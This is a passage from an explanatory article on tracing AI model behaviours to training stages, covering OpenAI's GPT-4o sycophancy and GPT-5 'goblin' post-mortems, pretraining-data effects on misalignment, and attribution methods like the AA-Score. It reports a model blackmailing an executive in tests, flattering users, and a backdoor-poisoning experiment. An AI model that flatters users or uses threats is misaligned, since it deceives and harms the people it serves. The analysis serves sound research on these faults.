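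Tice and colleagues then gave all four models identical supervised fine-tuning and DPO. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good examples still chose the misaligned action 9 percent of the time on the article questions, compared with 34 percent for the unfiltered model. Pretraining text can therefore affect a finished assistant's behaviour, at least after this kind of post-training.

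The model trained on extra documents about misbehaving AIs also did better than the unfiltered one after post-training. Tice and colleagues suggest that later training may target bad behaviour more easily when the model is already familiar with it. But when they added such documents only near the end of pretraining, some models remained more misaligned after post-training. Whether the documents made the final model better or worse thus depended on when they appeared, which is hard to reconcile with a simple claim that stories about evil AIs cause misalignment.

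### From small models to Claude

Tice and colleagues trained each version only once, which took about 20,000 hours on a high-end processor, so chance differences between runs could account for some of the smaller effects. Their models were also too weak to work as email agents. How a model chooses between two described actions may not predict whether it would write a threat after reading an inbox and discovering an affair.

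It is also unclear how these effects change with scale. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) inserted short first-person reflections on values into pretraining documents, either from the beginning of pretraining or only near the end. With the larger of their two models, only early insertion improved choices on unfamiliar moral dilemmas. The advantage of starting early was about 4 points for a model with 1.7 billion parameters and 19 points for one with 3 billion, which was also trained on five times as much text. Tice and colleagues found that late insertion gave most of the benefit. The two experiments used different texts and tests, but their results support conflicting predictions for a model of Claude's size.

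Later training is probably the biggest obstacle to applying these results to Claude. Tice and colleagues used no reinforcement learning, which is a large part of how Anthropic trains Claude. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* examined the same hypothesis in March 2026. According to Baines and colleagues' summary, the effects of such documents tended to disappear when models were trained to reason, and there was no clear improvement on more realistic tests. Anthropic found that the benefits of its documents lasted through reinforcement learning, but the tasks used in that training targeted harmlessness, so one would expect good behaviour to survive.

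Pretraining text seems to matter most when later training leaves a question open. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models with identical fine-tuning could adopt different values depending on the documents they had been trained on earlier. In the shipping experiment, the fine-tuning was consistent with both motives, and models followed the one described in their earlier documents about 90 percent of the time, whichever motive it was. Anthropic's third explanation describes this situation. If that explanation is right, the pretraining text and the gap in safety training were both necessary for most of the blackmail, and each could have a PN close to 1.

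## OpenAI's post-mortems: flattery in GPT-4o and goblins in GPT-5 models

OpenAI has published explanations of two habits that ChatGPT, its chat assistant, picked up from training. In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o made it flatter users so heavily that OpenAI withdrew the update within days. A year later, the company explained why its GPT-5 models kept mentioning goblins. That habit was harmless, but OpenAI described in unusual detail how it traced the cause, and a developer could trace a dangerous habit in the same way. Only OpenAI can repeat the training in either case.

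### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers call this tendency to please the user sycophancy. Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

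The company and its staff gave three explanations within a week. An employee first blamed the system prompt and announced an "antidote". On his blog, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) compared the old and new prompts, which an outsider had extracted from ChatGPT, and picked out an instruction in the old one to "match the user's vibe". OpenAI later confirmed that this phrase was not the cause, and other observers noted that it had been in the prompt for much longer. The new prompt was a temporary workaround that could help without correcting the cause.

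OpenAI's first formal statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed an excessive focus on short-term feedback. Its fuller account of 2 May named several changes, including new ways of using user feedback, memory (what ChatGPT retains about a user) and fresher data. Each had "looked beneficial individually", but OpenAI's "early assessment" was that together they may have caused the sycophancy. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believed the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

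### How separate changes can combine

Causes interact when the effect of one depends on whether another is present. Suppose a model can give an honest answer or a flattering one, and training favours whichever earns more reward. The primary signal gives the honest answer a lead of 2 points, and changes A and B each give the flattering answer an extra 1.5. With only one change, the honest answer still wins by half a point. With both, the flattering answer wins by one point, so each change is necessary for the flattery but not sufficient.

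The table compares this case with two others. All the numbers are invented.

| Points added to the flattering answer | Winner with A only | Winner with B only | Winner with both (the update) | Winner with neither (the rollback) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A adds 1.5, B adds 1.5 | honest | honest | flattering | honest |
| A adds 2.5, B adds 2.5 | flattering | flattering | flattering | honest |
| A adds 3, B adds 0 | flattering | honest | flattering | honest |

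The last two columns are the same in every row, and they are the only conditions ChatGPT's users experienced. The excessive flattery appeared with the update and disappeared with the rollback, which is good evidence that the bundle of changes was necessary for it. But the rollback cannot show whether both changes were needed, whether either alone would have been enough, or whether only one of them caused the flattery.

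OpenAI's separate tests of each change don't fill in the middle columns, because none of the evaluations it used to approve releases tracked sycophancy. It also ran A/B tests, which compare the reactions of a small group of users given the new version with those of other users. These mainly measured whether people liked the new version, and people may like being flattered. A change could therefore have looked beneficial on its own while causing all of the sycophancy, as A does in the last row. Testing every combination of the three named changes would take eight versions of the model. OpenAI has not published a sycophancy rate even for the two versions it released, so outsiders cannot calculate a probability of necessity (PN) for the bundle.

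Two details make the rollback a less controlled experiment. First, OpenAI changed the system prompt a day before it began to restore the old model, and it didn't state in its posts which prompt the restored model used. Second, chief executive Sam Altman blamed "the last couple of GPT-4o updates" (Live Science, *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users*, 2025). If he was right, the version that OpenAI restored already had some of the problem.

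### The same suspects in other models

GPT-4o would probably have been somewhat sycophantic without the update, even if the update was necessary for the excess. Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested 741 checkpoints from 30 open model lineages. They wrote a moral verdict into the model's side of a conversation, had the user disagree, and measured how much more often the model abandoned the verdict than it did after a neutral remark. In most lineages, models already gave way to users before post-training. Between the base model and the released one, this difference typically rose or fell by about 11 percentage points, depending on the lineage.

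Researchers at Meta have separately tested possible causes of sycophancy similar to those OpenAI suspected. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) counted agreement as sycophantic only when the situation called for correction or doubt. They first examined three human preference datasets. In Chatbot Arena, where ordinary users vote between two responses, the preferred response was more agreeable 28.4 percent of the time and less agreeable 19.8 percent of the time. This gap of 8.6 percentage points widened to 23.4 when the user had made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim. In Community Alignment, which gathered judgements from annotators in five countries, the corresponding gap was slightly negative. Whether feedback rewards sycophancy therefore depends on who gives it and what they are asked to judge.

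In the Meta study, placing a profile of the user directly before the question, as a form of memory, raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 points on average across 14 models. OpenAI was more hesitant about memory. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. The Meta result makes memory a more plausible cause, although it concerns information supplied during a conversation rather than a change in training.

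Bhattacharjee and colleagues also trained a small Llama model with an automated grader. The model agreed inappropriately about 3 points more often when the grading instructions emphasised values such as supportiveness than when the instructions suppressed them. The researchers had chosen values likely to have this effect. None of their experiments combined the suspected causes, so they give no estimate of how much the changes to GPT-4o interacted.

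### Tracing the goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit of mentioning goblins through several models, starting with the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, when users complained that the model was overfamiliar. OpenAI checked the model for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of creatures in its answers asked colleagues to include "goblin" and "gremlin" in the check. Since the launch, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 percent and use of "gremlin" by 52 percent.

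A rise of 175 percent means the word "goblin" became 2.75 times as common. If nothing else had changed, about 64 percent of the later uses would have been due to the new model. But users and their questions may have changed too, and OpenAI thought the habit might have begun earlier.

GPT-5.4 mentioned goblins even more often, and this time OpenAI compared ChatGPT's selectable personalities. The system prompt for one of them, "Nerdy", included instructions to be a playful mentor and to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy accounted for 2.5 percent of responses but 66.7 percent of goblin mentions. OpenAI reasoned that a habit from a general internet trend would have been spread more evenly across personalities.

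Dividing each group's share of mentions by its share of responses gives the relative frequency:

(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

Mentions of goblins were therefore about 78 times as frequent per response under the Nerdy personality as elsewhere. This ratio compares two ways of using finished models. Even as an estimate of the personality's effect, it is imperfect, because users chose the personality themselves, and those who like a nerdy assistant may also ask more questions about fantasy games.

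The figure does not measure the effect of the personality's training reward. OpenAI applied that reward only when the model had the Nerdy prompt, but the training changed parameters the model uses in every conversation. The reward therefore also affected the responses without Nerdy, a form of spillover between treated and untreated cases. Invented numbers for mentions per million responses illustrate the consequence.

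| | With Nerdy | Without Nerdy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained without the reward | 780 | 10 | 78 |
| Model trained with the reward | 7,800 | 100 | 78 |

Here the reward has made mentions of goblins ten times as common everywhere, yet the ratio between the columns is the same as if the reward had no effect. OpenAI's data resemble this pattern, since mentions rose during training by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt. Measuring the reward's effect requires comparing the rows of the table, but OpenAI has published figures from only one row.

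### The reward audit

OpenAI then looked for a reward that could have encouraged the habit. Using Codex, its coding agent, it compared reinforcement learning outputs containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with other outputs for the same task. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to score outputs containing either word higher in 76.2 percent of the datasets. That figure doesn't show how much higher the scores were.

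Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain why such a difference matters. 

For one prompt and weak optimisation, they show that training changes the frequency of a behaviour by approximately

β · p(1 − p) · (r₁ − r₀)

Here p is the share of the model's outputs that showed the behaviour before training, r₁ and r₀ are the average rewards of outputs with and without it, and β is how strongly training optimises for the reward. If outputs with goblins get higher rewards on average, goblins become more common. Under stronger optimisation, a few outputs with extremely high rewards can outweigh the averages and even reverse the direction of the change.

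The audit estimated whether r₁ was greater than r₀, but it did not establish that the word itself earned the extra reward. Outputs that mention goblins may also be more playful in other ways, and OpenAI had designed the reward to favour playfulness. The habit would grow in either case, but the right fix would differ. If playfulness was earning the reward, penalising "goblin" might lead to another verbal tic in its place. OpenAI could test this without retraining by replacing "goblin" with "bug" in otherwise identical outputs and scoring both versions, but it has not reported doing so.

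The formula also treats each prompt separately, so a reward given only under the Nerdy prompt would have no effect on responses to other prompts. Explaining why the behaviour spread to them requires something the formula omits, such as parameters shared between prompts or the reuse of outputs in later training.

### When a habit leaves its original setting

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, ran retraining experiments inspired by the goblins. They fine-tuned small open models on answers that mentioned goblins, using a different system prompt for each model. When the prompt was taken from the first sentence of the Nerdy prompt, the habit stayed mostly confined to it, with a mention rate 62 percentage points higher than under other prompts. The habit spread to other prompts much more when the training prompt was "You are a helpful assistant". Qwen3-4B, for example,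 mentioned goblins in 56 percent of answers under that prompt and 39 percent under others.

They also trained models in two stages, first without a system prompt and then with one that set a persona. The table shows how often the models mentioned goblins under prompts other than the one used in the second stage.

| Goblin training | Answers mentioning goblins (%) |
|---|---|
| First stage only, no system prompt | 46.4 |
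| Second stage only, persona prompt | 0.4 |
| Both stages | 68.0 |

The second stage by itself produced almost no goblins under other prompts, but it added 21.6 points when it followed the first. For an answer that mentions goblins after both stages, PN is at least 0.99 for the first stage and at least 0.32 for the second. Some of the interaction may come from the greater total amount of goblin training. Even so, the experiment includes the separate conditions that are missing from OpenAI's account.

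These results make it plausible that goblins spread more easily once they had entered ChatGPT's general training. They don't measure how much this happened in GPT-5 models, because Zhao and colleagues taught the habit with examples, while OpenAI's models acquired it through rewards. The two cases are also more alike than the words "confined" and "spread" suggest, because OpenAI's goblins were still heavily concentrated in one personality, Nerdy, when it described them as spreading. Goblins were 78 times as frequent under Nerdy as elsewhere, compared with about 160 times as frequent under Zhao and colleagues' training prompt after the second stage alone.

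### Why the goblins came back

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions of goblins became less common in GPT-5.4 Thinking. If the conversations that had used Nerdy had come to mention goblins only as often as other conversations, mentions across ChatGPT would have fallen by about 66 percent without any change to a model's parameters. The fall therefore supports the claim that the personality led the model to mention goblins during use, but it is not evidence about the training reward.

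OpenAI removed the reward and filtered out data containing creature words for future training, but GPT-5.5 had already begun training. GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4, even when OpenAI left Nerdy out of the comparison. Employees noticed this as soon as they tested the model in Codex. Users noticed it too. *OpenAI’s ‘goblin’ problem*, in The Indian Express, quotes one whose assistant kept calling software bugs "gremlins" and "goblins".

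As a stopgap, OpenAI told the model in Codex not to mention such creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant", as quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*.

OpenAI attributes the goblins' return to a feedback loop. The reward favoured playful answers, some of which contained goblins, so the model produced more of them. OpenAI then used model outputs as examples for supervised fine-tuning, which made the next model more likely to mention goblins. When OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data, it found many examples with goblins and gremlins. It also identified mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

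A habit that needed a reward to start can thus continue without one. Suppose that a reward leads one model to produce 100 goblins per million responses, and that each later model inherits 80 percent of its predecessor's rate through reused outputs. If the developer removes the reward after the first model, the next three will produce 80, 64 and 51 goblins per million. These goblins still depend on the original reward, because without it there would have been none to copy. If each model instead inherited more than 100 percent of the previous rate, the habit would grow even without the reward.

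Anyone who claims that the reward was necessary therefore has to specify when they imagine removing it. Removing it before the first model was trained would show where the habit came from, while removing it only from the next model's training would show whether that is enough to fix the habit. In this example it is not enough unless the developer also filters the data.

It is unclear whether GPT-5.5 fits this example, because OpenAI has not said whether the Nerdy reward was still active during that model's training. If it was, the reward and the reused outputs could both have produced goblins, and either might have been enough on its own.

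### The missing retraining comparison

Most of the investigation consisted of observation, and where OpenAI did intervene, it usually changed something other than training.

| Step | Kind of evidence | What OpenAI changed |
|---|---|---|
| Counting creature words before and after GPT-5.1 | Observation | Nothing for the purpose of the test |
| Comparing Nerdy with other traffic | Observation | Nothing, since users chose the personality |
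| Auditing the rewards | Observation | Nothing, since the outputs already existed |
| Tracking mentions during training, with and without the Nerdy prompt | Intervention on the prompt, observation of training | The prompt |
| Retiring Nerdy | Intervention on the product | The available personalities |
| Adding the Codex instruction | Intervention on the prompt | The model's instructions |
| Removing the reward and filtering the data | Intervention on later training | Both together, with no resulting mention rate published |

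The findings are still consistent with one another. The audit found a reward that favoured the words, the words were concentrated where that reward applied, and the fine-tuning data could have passed them on to later models. But other parts of training were changing at the same time, and any of them could have contributed to the rise outside the Nerdy personality.

OpenAI did not publish a comparison between two models trained from the same checkpoint, one with the Nerdy reward and one without. Separating the effect of the reward from that of the reused outputs would take four versions of GPT-5.5, one for each combination of keeping or removing the reward and keeping or filtering the creature examples. For later models, OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the examples together. A successor without goblins would therefore leave the same uncertainty as the GPT-4o rollback, since either change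 might have been enough to remove them.

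## Estimating the effect of a training stage without retraining

OpenAI could have isolated the effect of the Nerdy reward by training the model again without it, but few developers will pay for a second run just to explain a fault. In *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026) use records from a model's original training run to estimate how the finished model would behave if the updates from one stage had not occurred. They have so far tested the method only on small models, and the largest language model of stated size has 410 million parameters.

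### The skipped-stage counterfactual

A stage can be any set of updates, such as a whole round of fine-tuning or ten batches in the middle of one. The treatment T equals 1 if those updates took place and 0 if not. The observed trajectory is the series of states the model passed through during training. Each state consists of the parameters θ and a velocity v, a running total of recent gradients. The counterfactual trajectory is identical until the stage begins. From then on, the state does not change at any update in the stage, and all other updates use the same batches in the same order.

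Call the final parameters θ(1) with the stage and θ(0) without it. The effect of the stage on the model's behaviour for an input x is

τ = γ(x, θ(1)) − γ(x, θ(0))

Here γ measures behaviour. Zhang and colleagues use the log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to a specified answer. If that answer is harmful, a positive τ means the stage made it more likely.

This definition closely follows Pearl's three steps. The abduction step is keeping the actual run's starting parameters and data order, which are the background noise terms. The action step is skipping the stage, and the prediction step is carrying out the remaining updates. Retraining with fresh random choices, as Paulo and colleagues did with the career advice, instead estimates an effect averaged over many possible runs.

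For the last stage of training, θ(0) is the checkpoint from before the stage, so comparing it with the checkpoint from after the stage gives the effect directly, as with DPO in OLMo 2. Earlier stages are harder because every later stage would have started from different weights.

### From one update to a whole stage

The derivation assumes that the developer trains with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which moves the parameters a short distance against the gradient of the loss on each batch. At step k, with average gradient gₖ, the update is

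vₖ₊₁ = μvₖ + gₖ + λθₖ

θₖ₊₁ = θₖ − ηₖvₖ₊₁

The learning rate ηₖ sets the step size. The momentum factor μ, often 0.9, is the fraction of the old velocity that carries over. Weight decay λ pulls every parameter towards zero. Zhang and colleagues compute their accountability attribution score, or AA-Score, in four steps.

1. Find the difference that a single update t makes. Immediately afterwards, the parameters differ by −ηₜvₜ₊₁ from what they would have been, and the velocity differs by vₜ₊₁ − vₜ. Both figures are exact.
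2. Carry this difference through each later update. If Δθ and Δv are the differences before update k, the differences after it are approximately

   Δθₖ₊₁ = (I − ηₖ(Hₖ + λI))Δθₖ − ηₖμΔvₖ

   Δvₖ₊₁ = (Hₖ + λI)Δθₖ + μΔvₖ

Hₖ is the Hessian, which describes how the loss on batch k curves, and I is the identity matrix. The four coefficients form a propagator matrix, and multiplying the matrices for all later updates gives the difference at the end of training.
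3. Take the dot product of the final difference in parameters with the gradient of γ. This converts a change in parameters into a change in behaviour.
4. Add up the results for all updates in the stage.

The Hessian appears because two copies of a model with slightly different parameters get slightly different gradients. The next update brings the copies closer together where the loss curves upwards and drives them apart where it curves downwards. Weight decay acts like extra upward curvature, so differences fade sooner. Momentum has a delayed effect because each update leaves some velocity that keeps moving the parameters at later steps.

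A high learning rate during the stage makes the initial difference larger, while a high rate afterwards makes it fade faster where the loss function curves upwards. Developers often lower the rate towards the end of training, which helps to preserve what the model learned just before that.

Only the third step depends on the input and the behaviour, so a developer can compute the parameter differences once and reuse them for any new question about the model.

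### A model with one parameter

Suppose a model has one parameter θ, and the loss on each example is ½(θ − a)², where a is that example's target. Training uses gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1 and no momentum or weight decay. θ is 0.5 when the stage begins. The stage consists of one update on an example with target 2.5, which moves θ by 0.1 × (2.5 − 0.5) = 0.2, to 0.7. After the stage, training continues for ten more updates on examples with target 1.

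Each of these later updates closes a tenth of the remaining distance to 1. The observed trajectory ends at about 0.895 and the counterfactual one at about 0.826. The difference is 0.2 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.07, so roughly a third of the stage's effect remains. With a later learning rate of 0.01, the difference would be about 0.18.

The propagator gives exactly the same answer because the curvature of this loss is 1 everywhere, so the factor 1 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.9 applies to both trajectories. If the behaviour measure is a straight line, the estimated effect on behaviour is also exact. For γ = 3θ, that effect is about 0.21.

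In a neural network the curvature varies with the parameters, but the score uses only the curvature along the observed trajectory. If the average curvature between the two trajectories were 0.5 instead of 1, the original difference of 0.2 would shrink to about 0.12, but the score would still be 0.07. With a curvature of −1, each update would multiply the difference by 1.1, so it would grow to 0.52 after ten steps.

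Zhang and colleagues prove an upper limit on the error of such estimates. The limit rises with the square of the total distance that the stage moved the model's parameters, and exponentially with the learning rate and the number of steps since the stage began. It is therefore lowest for late, gentle fine-tuning and highest for pretraining, which comes first and moves the parameters furthest. The real error may be much smaller than the limit, but the limit does not show that the method is accurate enough for a question like the origin of Claude's blackmail.

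The influence of early training examples can also fade. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024) estimates the effect of removing one example from one step of one run. Its method, Data Value Embedding, uses the same product of later updates as the AA-Score but assumes SGD without momentum or weight decay. An early example about quantum computing loses influence if many similar examples follow, because they would have taught the model much the same thing. Data Value Embedding can give two copies of an example different scores depending on when they appear in training, which influence functions cannot do. In a training run of a 410-million-parameter model, the most influential data came in a very short period at the start and a longer one towards the end.

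### Stages with many updates

Adding up the effects of single updates causes another error, even in the one-parameter model. The published formula estimates the effect of removing each update while keeping the rest of the stage. Suppose θ starts at 0 and every update in the stage has target 1. The table compares how far the stage moves θ with the sum of the single-update effects, measured at the end of the stage.

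| Updates in the stage | True shift | Sum of single-update effects |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.39 |
| 50 | 0.99 | 0.03 |

With 50 updates, removing any one makes almost no difference because the other 49 compensate. This is overdetermination again, and it would lead an investigator to conclude that a stage had little effect when it was responsible for nearly all of the result.

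The proof of the error limit avoids the problem by using a different calculation from the published sum. It adds the stage's updates together first, then carries the total through later training. For an unbroken stage, that total is the difference between the checkpoints at its start and end. In the one-parameter model, this calculation is exact for a stage of any length, so it looks like the better choice for a full round of fine-tuning.

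### Agreement with actual retraining

Zhang and colleagues first studied a network of just over 100,000 parameters trained on handwritten digits. In one test, they trained it without any 4s except for a single one inserted at step 30. That step got the highest score for recognising the same image. It also helped the network recognise other 4s, but slightly hurt its recognition of 9s, which look similar. In another test, they mislabelled five consecutive batches, which received clearly negative scores.

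They then trained larger models in three stages, each with a different kind of data:

- ResNet-18, an image network with about 11 million parameters, learned to recognise blonde hair in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs.
- A Gemma 3 language model, whose size they do not state, learned to recognise toxic comments in the CivilComments dataset. The stages used comments that mentioned Christians, black people and men respectively.
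- DenseNet-121, with about 8 million parameters, learned to detect enlarged hearts in chest X-rays from the United States, Spain and Vietnam. The researchers trained only its final layer.

They retrained each model with one stage skipped and compared the actual change for each test example with the estimate. The table gives the correlations and includes those for an adapted version of Data Value Embedding for comparison.

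| Data | Method | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | Data Value Embedding | 0.44 | 0.63 | 0.42 |
| Faces | AA-Score | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| Comments | Data Value Embedding | 0.78 | 0.96 | 0.85 |
| Comments | AA-Score | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| X-rays | Data Value Embedding | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| X-rays | AA-Score | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.74 |

The AA-Score did better in eight of the nine comparisons, and it predicted quite well which comments or X-rays a stage would affect most. But a correlation does not measure whether the estimated effects were the right size. It would still be 1 if every estimate were half the true value, so these experiments could have missed the underestimate in the previous table. Each correlation also covers only one stage, so it does not show that the scores correctly identify which stage mattered most.

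The X-ray result for stage 3 is surprisingly low, since the last stage should be the easiest to estimate. No later training followed it, so the error must have arisen within the stage itself or in the conversion from parameters to behaviour. The X-ray stages were also short, with only 40 updates each (two passes through 1,000 images in batches of 50).

### Removing the stages with the highest scores

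The most practical experiments concerned spurious correlations, where a feature helps predict the label in the training data without being the reason for it. Zhang and colleagues used two datasets that already contain such correlations. In CelebA, hair colour is correlated with gender, and in CivilComments, words for religious and other groups are correlated with toxicity.

They split one training run into ten stages, each with 200 updates for the faces and 10 for the comments. They then scored each stage by its effect on the confounding label, for example by treating the model's answer about blonde hair as a guess about gender, and retrained without the stages with the most extreme scores. For the comments, skipping the three highest-scoring stages lowered the likelihood of the confounding label, and skipping the two stages with negative scores raised it. For the faces, the log-likelihood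 of the gender label fell by 0.113 without the two highest-scoring stages and rose by 0.086 without the lowest-scoring one.

The scores thus predicted the direction of each change, but it is less clear that the retrained models relied less on gender. The face test set contained equal numbers of blonde and non-blonde men and women. On this set, a model that judged hair colour perfectly and ignored gender would have an average log-likelihood for gender of −0.71 if it were 60 percent confident in each answer, and −1.20 if it were 90 percent confident. A fall of 0.113 could therefore come from a change in confidence. Zhang and colleagues also report no control in which they skipped stages at random, comparable to the random removals in the OLMo 2 experiment.

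Harmful examples are harder to trace when they are spread across batches. In a further test on small photographs, some training images contained a backdoor, a pattern that teaches the model to give a chosen label whenever it appears. The scores clearly identified the poisoned batches when each batch was either all poisoned or all clean, but not when every batch contained some of both. If OLMo 2's bad preference pairs were mixed evenly through the data, scores for whole batches would have been little help in finding them.

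### Size, cost and records

For a model with p parameters, each propagator matrix has 2p rows and 2p columns. A model with seven billion parameters would need a matrix with about 2 × 10²⁰ entries for every update. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat each layer separately and ignore interactions between layers. They also suggest dividing large layers into blocks or tracing only some of the parameters.

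The experiments with Pythia language models of 70 to 410 million parameters used LoRA, a fine-tuning technique that leaves the original parameters fixed and trains a small set of additional ones. LoRA trained at most 788,000 parameters, so even the trained part of the largest model was much smaller than ResNet-18. For a stage of 20 updates, the correlations between the estimates and the results of retraining were between 0.87 and 0.99.

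Ignoring the Hessian altogether would be simpler but would introduce a large error. In the one-parameter model, the estimated difference would stay at its original value of 0.2, nearly three times the true figure.

Avoiding retraining does not always save computing time either. For the 410-million-parameter model and 8,000 comments, normal fine-tuning took 979 seconds. Saving the extra records added 70 seconds and computing the scores took another 1,497, so the method added as much computing time as 1.6 fine-tuning runs. If a run has three equal stages and the developer has saved a checkpoint after each, retraining without the first stage means repeating two stages, without the second means repeating one, and without the third means repeating none. Retraining for all three would take as long as one full run and give exact answers. With ten stages it would take as long as 4.5 runs, and the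 estimate would be faster.

Obtaining the records is a bigger obstacle for most investigators. The method needs the gradients, optimiser states and settings from every update, so a developer has to decide to save them before anyone knows that the model will misbehave. Outsiders have none of these records for a commercial model. The formulas would also need changing for Adam, which developers more commonly use for language models. Adam scales each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients, and the running measure of that size would have to become a third part of the state.

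*Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024) introduces SOURCE, a method that needs far fewer records, so Bae and colleagues could use six checkpoints instead of a record of every update. SOURCE divides training into segments and treats the average gradient and curvature as constant within each one. If the ten later updates in the one-parameter model form a single segment, SOURCE replaces 0.9¹⁰ with e⁻¹ and estimates the remaining difference at 0.074, close to the true 0.070. In tests on models with up to 120 million parameters, SOURCE predicted the results of retraining without groups of examples better than earlier methods did.

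SOURCE estimates the average effect over different orderings of the data, because Bae and colleagues consider the effect in any single run too noisy. The average suits a developer choosing data for the next model. Someone who wants to know why a particular model did harm needs the effect in the run that produced it, which the AA-Score and Data Value Embedding are designed to estimate.

### Would the later data have stayed the same?

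The counterfactual trajectory and the retraining experiments both use the same later batches as the observed trajectory. This is reasonable when the developer fixed the data in advance, but doubtful for reinforcement learning, where a different model would have generated different responses to train on.

The goblins show how much this can matter, because OpenAI reused some of one model's outputs as fine-tuning data for the next. Skipping the Nerdy reward while keeping that data would leave most of the copied goblins in place. The score would then measure only the part of the reward's effect that passed directly from one set of parameters to the next. Estimating the total effect would also require working out what the later data would have contained without the reward.

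Developers can also create this dependence. If skipping a stage had left a model ruder, its developer might have noticed and added more examples of politeness. No calculation from training records can determine whether the developer would have done so.

### From a score to PN and PS

A difference in log-likelihood is neither a probability of necessity nor a probability of sufficiency, but for a single fixed response it is easy to get from one to the other. Let p1 and p0 be the probabilities that the model gives exactly that response with and without the stage. Then τ = log p1 − log p0, and the lower bound on PN from Tian and Pearl becomes

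(p1 − p0)/p1 = 1 − e^(−τ)

If τ is 0.69, the stage has doubled the probability of the response, so PN is at least one half.

PS also depends on the starting probability. A stage that raises the probability of a response from 0.001 to 0.002 has the same τ as one that raises it from 0.4 to 0.8. But the lower bound on PS is about 0.001 in the first case and 0.67 in the second.

Even the figure for PN applies only to one exact wording. Without the stage, a model that threatened an executive might have made the same threat in other words, and the harm would still have occurred. Averaging over test cases can also hide effects that cancel out. If a stage raises the log-likelihood of the harmful answer by 1 on half of the prompts and lowers it by 1 on the other half, the average effect is zero, even though PN for that answer is at least 0.63 on the first half.

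To estimate PN for the harm itself, an investigator needs harm rates. They could approximate the model without the stage by subtracting the estimated parameter difference from the finished model, then sample responses from both versions, count the harmful ones and apply the usual bounds. Zhang and colleagues do not report trying this. Their correlations do not show that the subtraction would be the right size, so the investigator would first have to check the method on a model small enough to retrain.

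## Causal evidence from a single training run

Estimating the effect of skipping a training stage requires records of every update, which developers rarely keep, but some comparisons within a training run require far fewer records. At any point in a run, the model has trained on some texts and not on others. If the two groups are otherwise alike, the model's behaviour on the texts it hasn't trained on shows roughly how it would have behaved on the others without that training. Researchers have found such groups in finished runs and have also created them by inserting texts into the training data before a run began.

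### Trained and untrained text

Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024) used this kind of comparison in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* to measure memorisation, which they define as the effect that training on a text has on the model's ability to predict it. Memorisation can be harmful in itself, for example if the text contains someone's medical history.

The obvious estimate is the model's log-likelihood on trained texts minus its log-likelihood on held-out ones. But the held-out texts may be harder to predict for other reasons. The developers of Pythia, the family of open models in the study, removed duplicates from the training data but not from the held-out data. Difference-in-differences, a method from econometrics, therefore compares how much each group improved:

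effect = [Y(trained, after) − Y(trained, before)] − [Y(untrained, after) − Y(untrained, before)]

Y is a group's average log-likelihood. "Before" is the last checkpoint before the model trained on the batch, and "after" is any later checkpoint.

Suppose researchers score how well a model predicts the last few words of each text. Between two checkpoints, the average score rises from −3.0 to −2.4 for the texts in one training batch and from −3.4 to −3.2 for held-out texts. The batch texts improved by 0.6 and the held-out texts by 0.2, so the effect of training on the batch is 0.4. Comparing only the final scores would have given 0.8, because the batch texts were already easier to predict at the first checkpoint.

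This calculation assumes parallel trends: without training on them, the trained texts would also have improved by 0.2. If they would have improved by 0.3, the true effect is only 0.3. Nobody can observe how much they would have improved without training, but an investigator can check whether the two groups were improving at the same rate before the batch. The method also assumes that a batch has no effect before the model trains on it, which is safe if the model sees each text only once.

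The result is an average for the batch, so it gives little information about any one text. An average gain of 0.4 could mean that every text gained 0.4, in which case the probability of necessity (PN) for the model producing those exact words is at least 1 − e^(−0.4), or 0.33, for each text. It could also mean that a fifth of the texts gained 2 and the others gained nothing. PN would then be at least 0.86 for that fifth, and the lower bound for the rest would be 0.

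Lesci and colleagues tracked 14,300 training sequences and 2,000 held-out ones at 96 points during the first pass through the training data, in Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Larger models memorised more and retained it for longer. A batch's immediate effect was greatest early in training, when the learning rate was high, but by the end of the pass many batches no longer had a detectable effect. The most recent batches had the strongest remaining effect. Lesci and colleagues suggest that large training steps make a model memorise new text strongly but also overwrite what it memorised earlier. That would be a reason for developers who have to include sensitive text to put it early in training.

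### Text on either side of a cutoff

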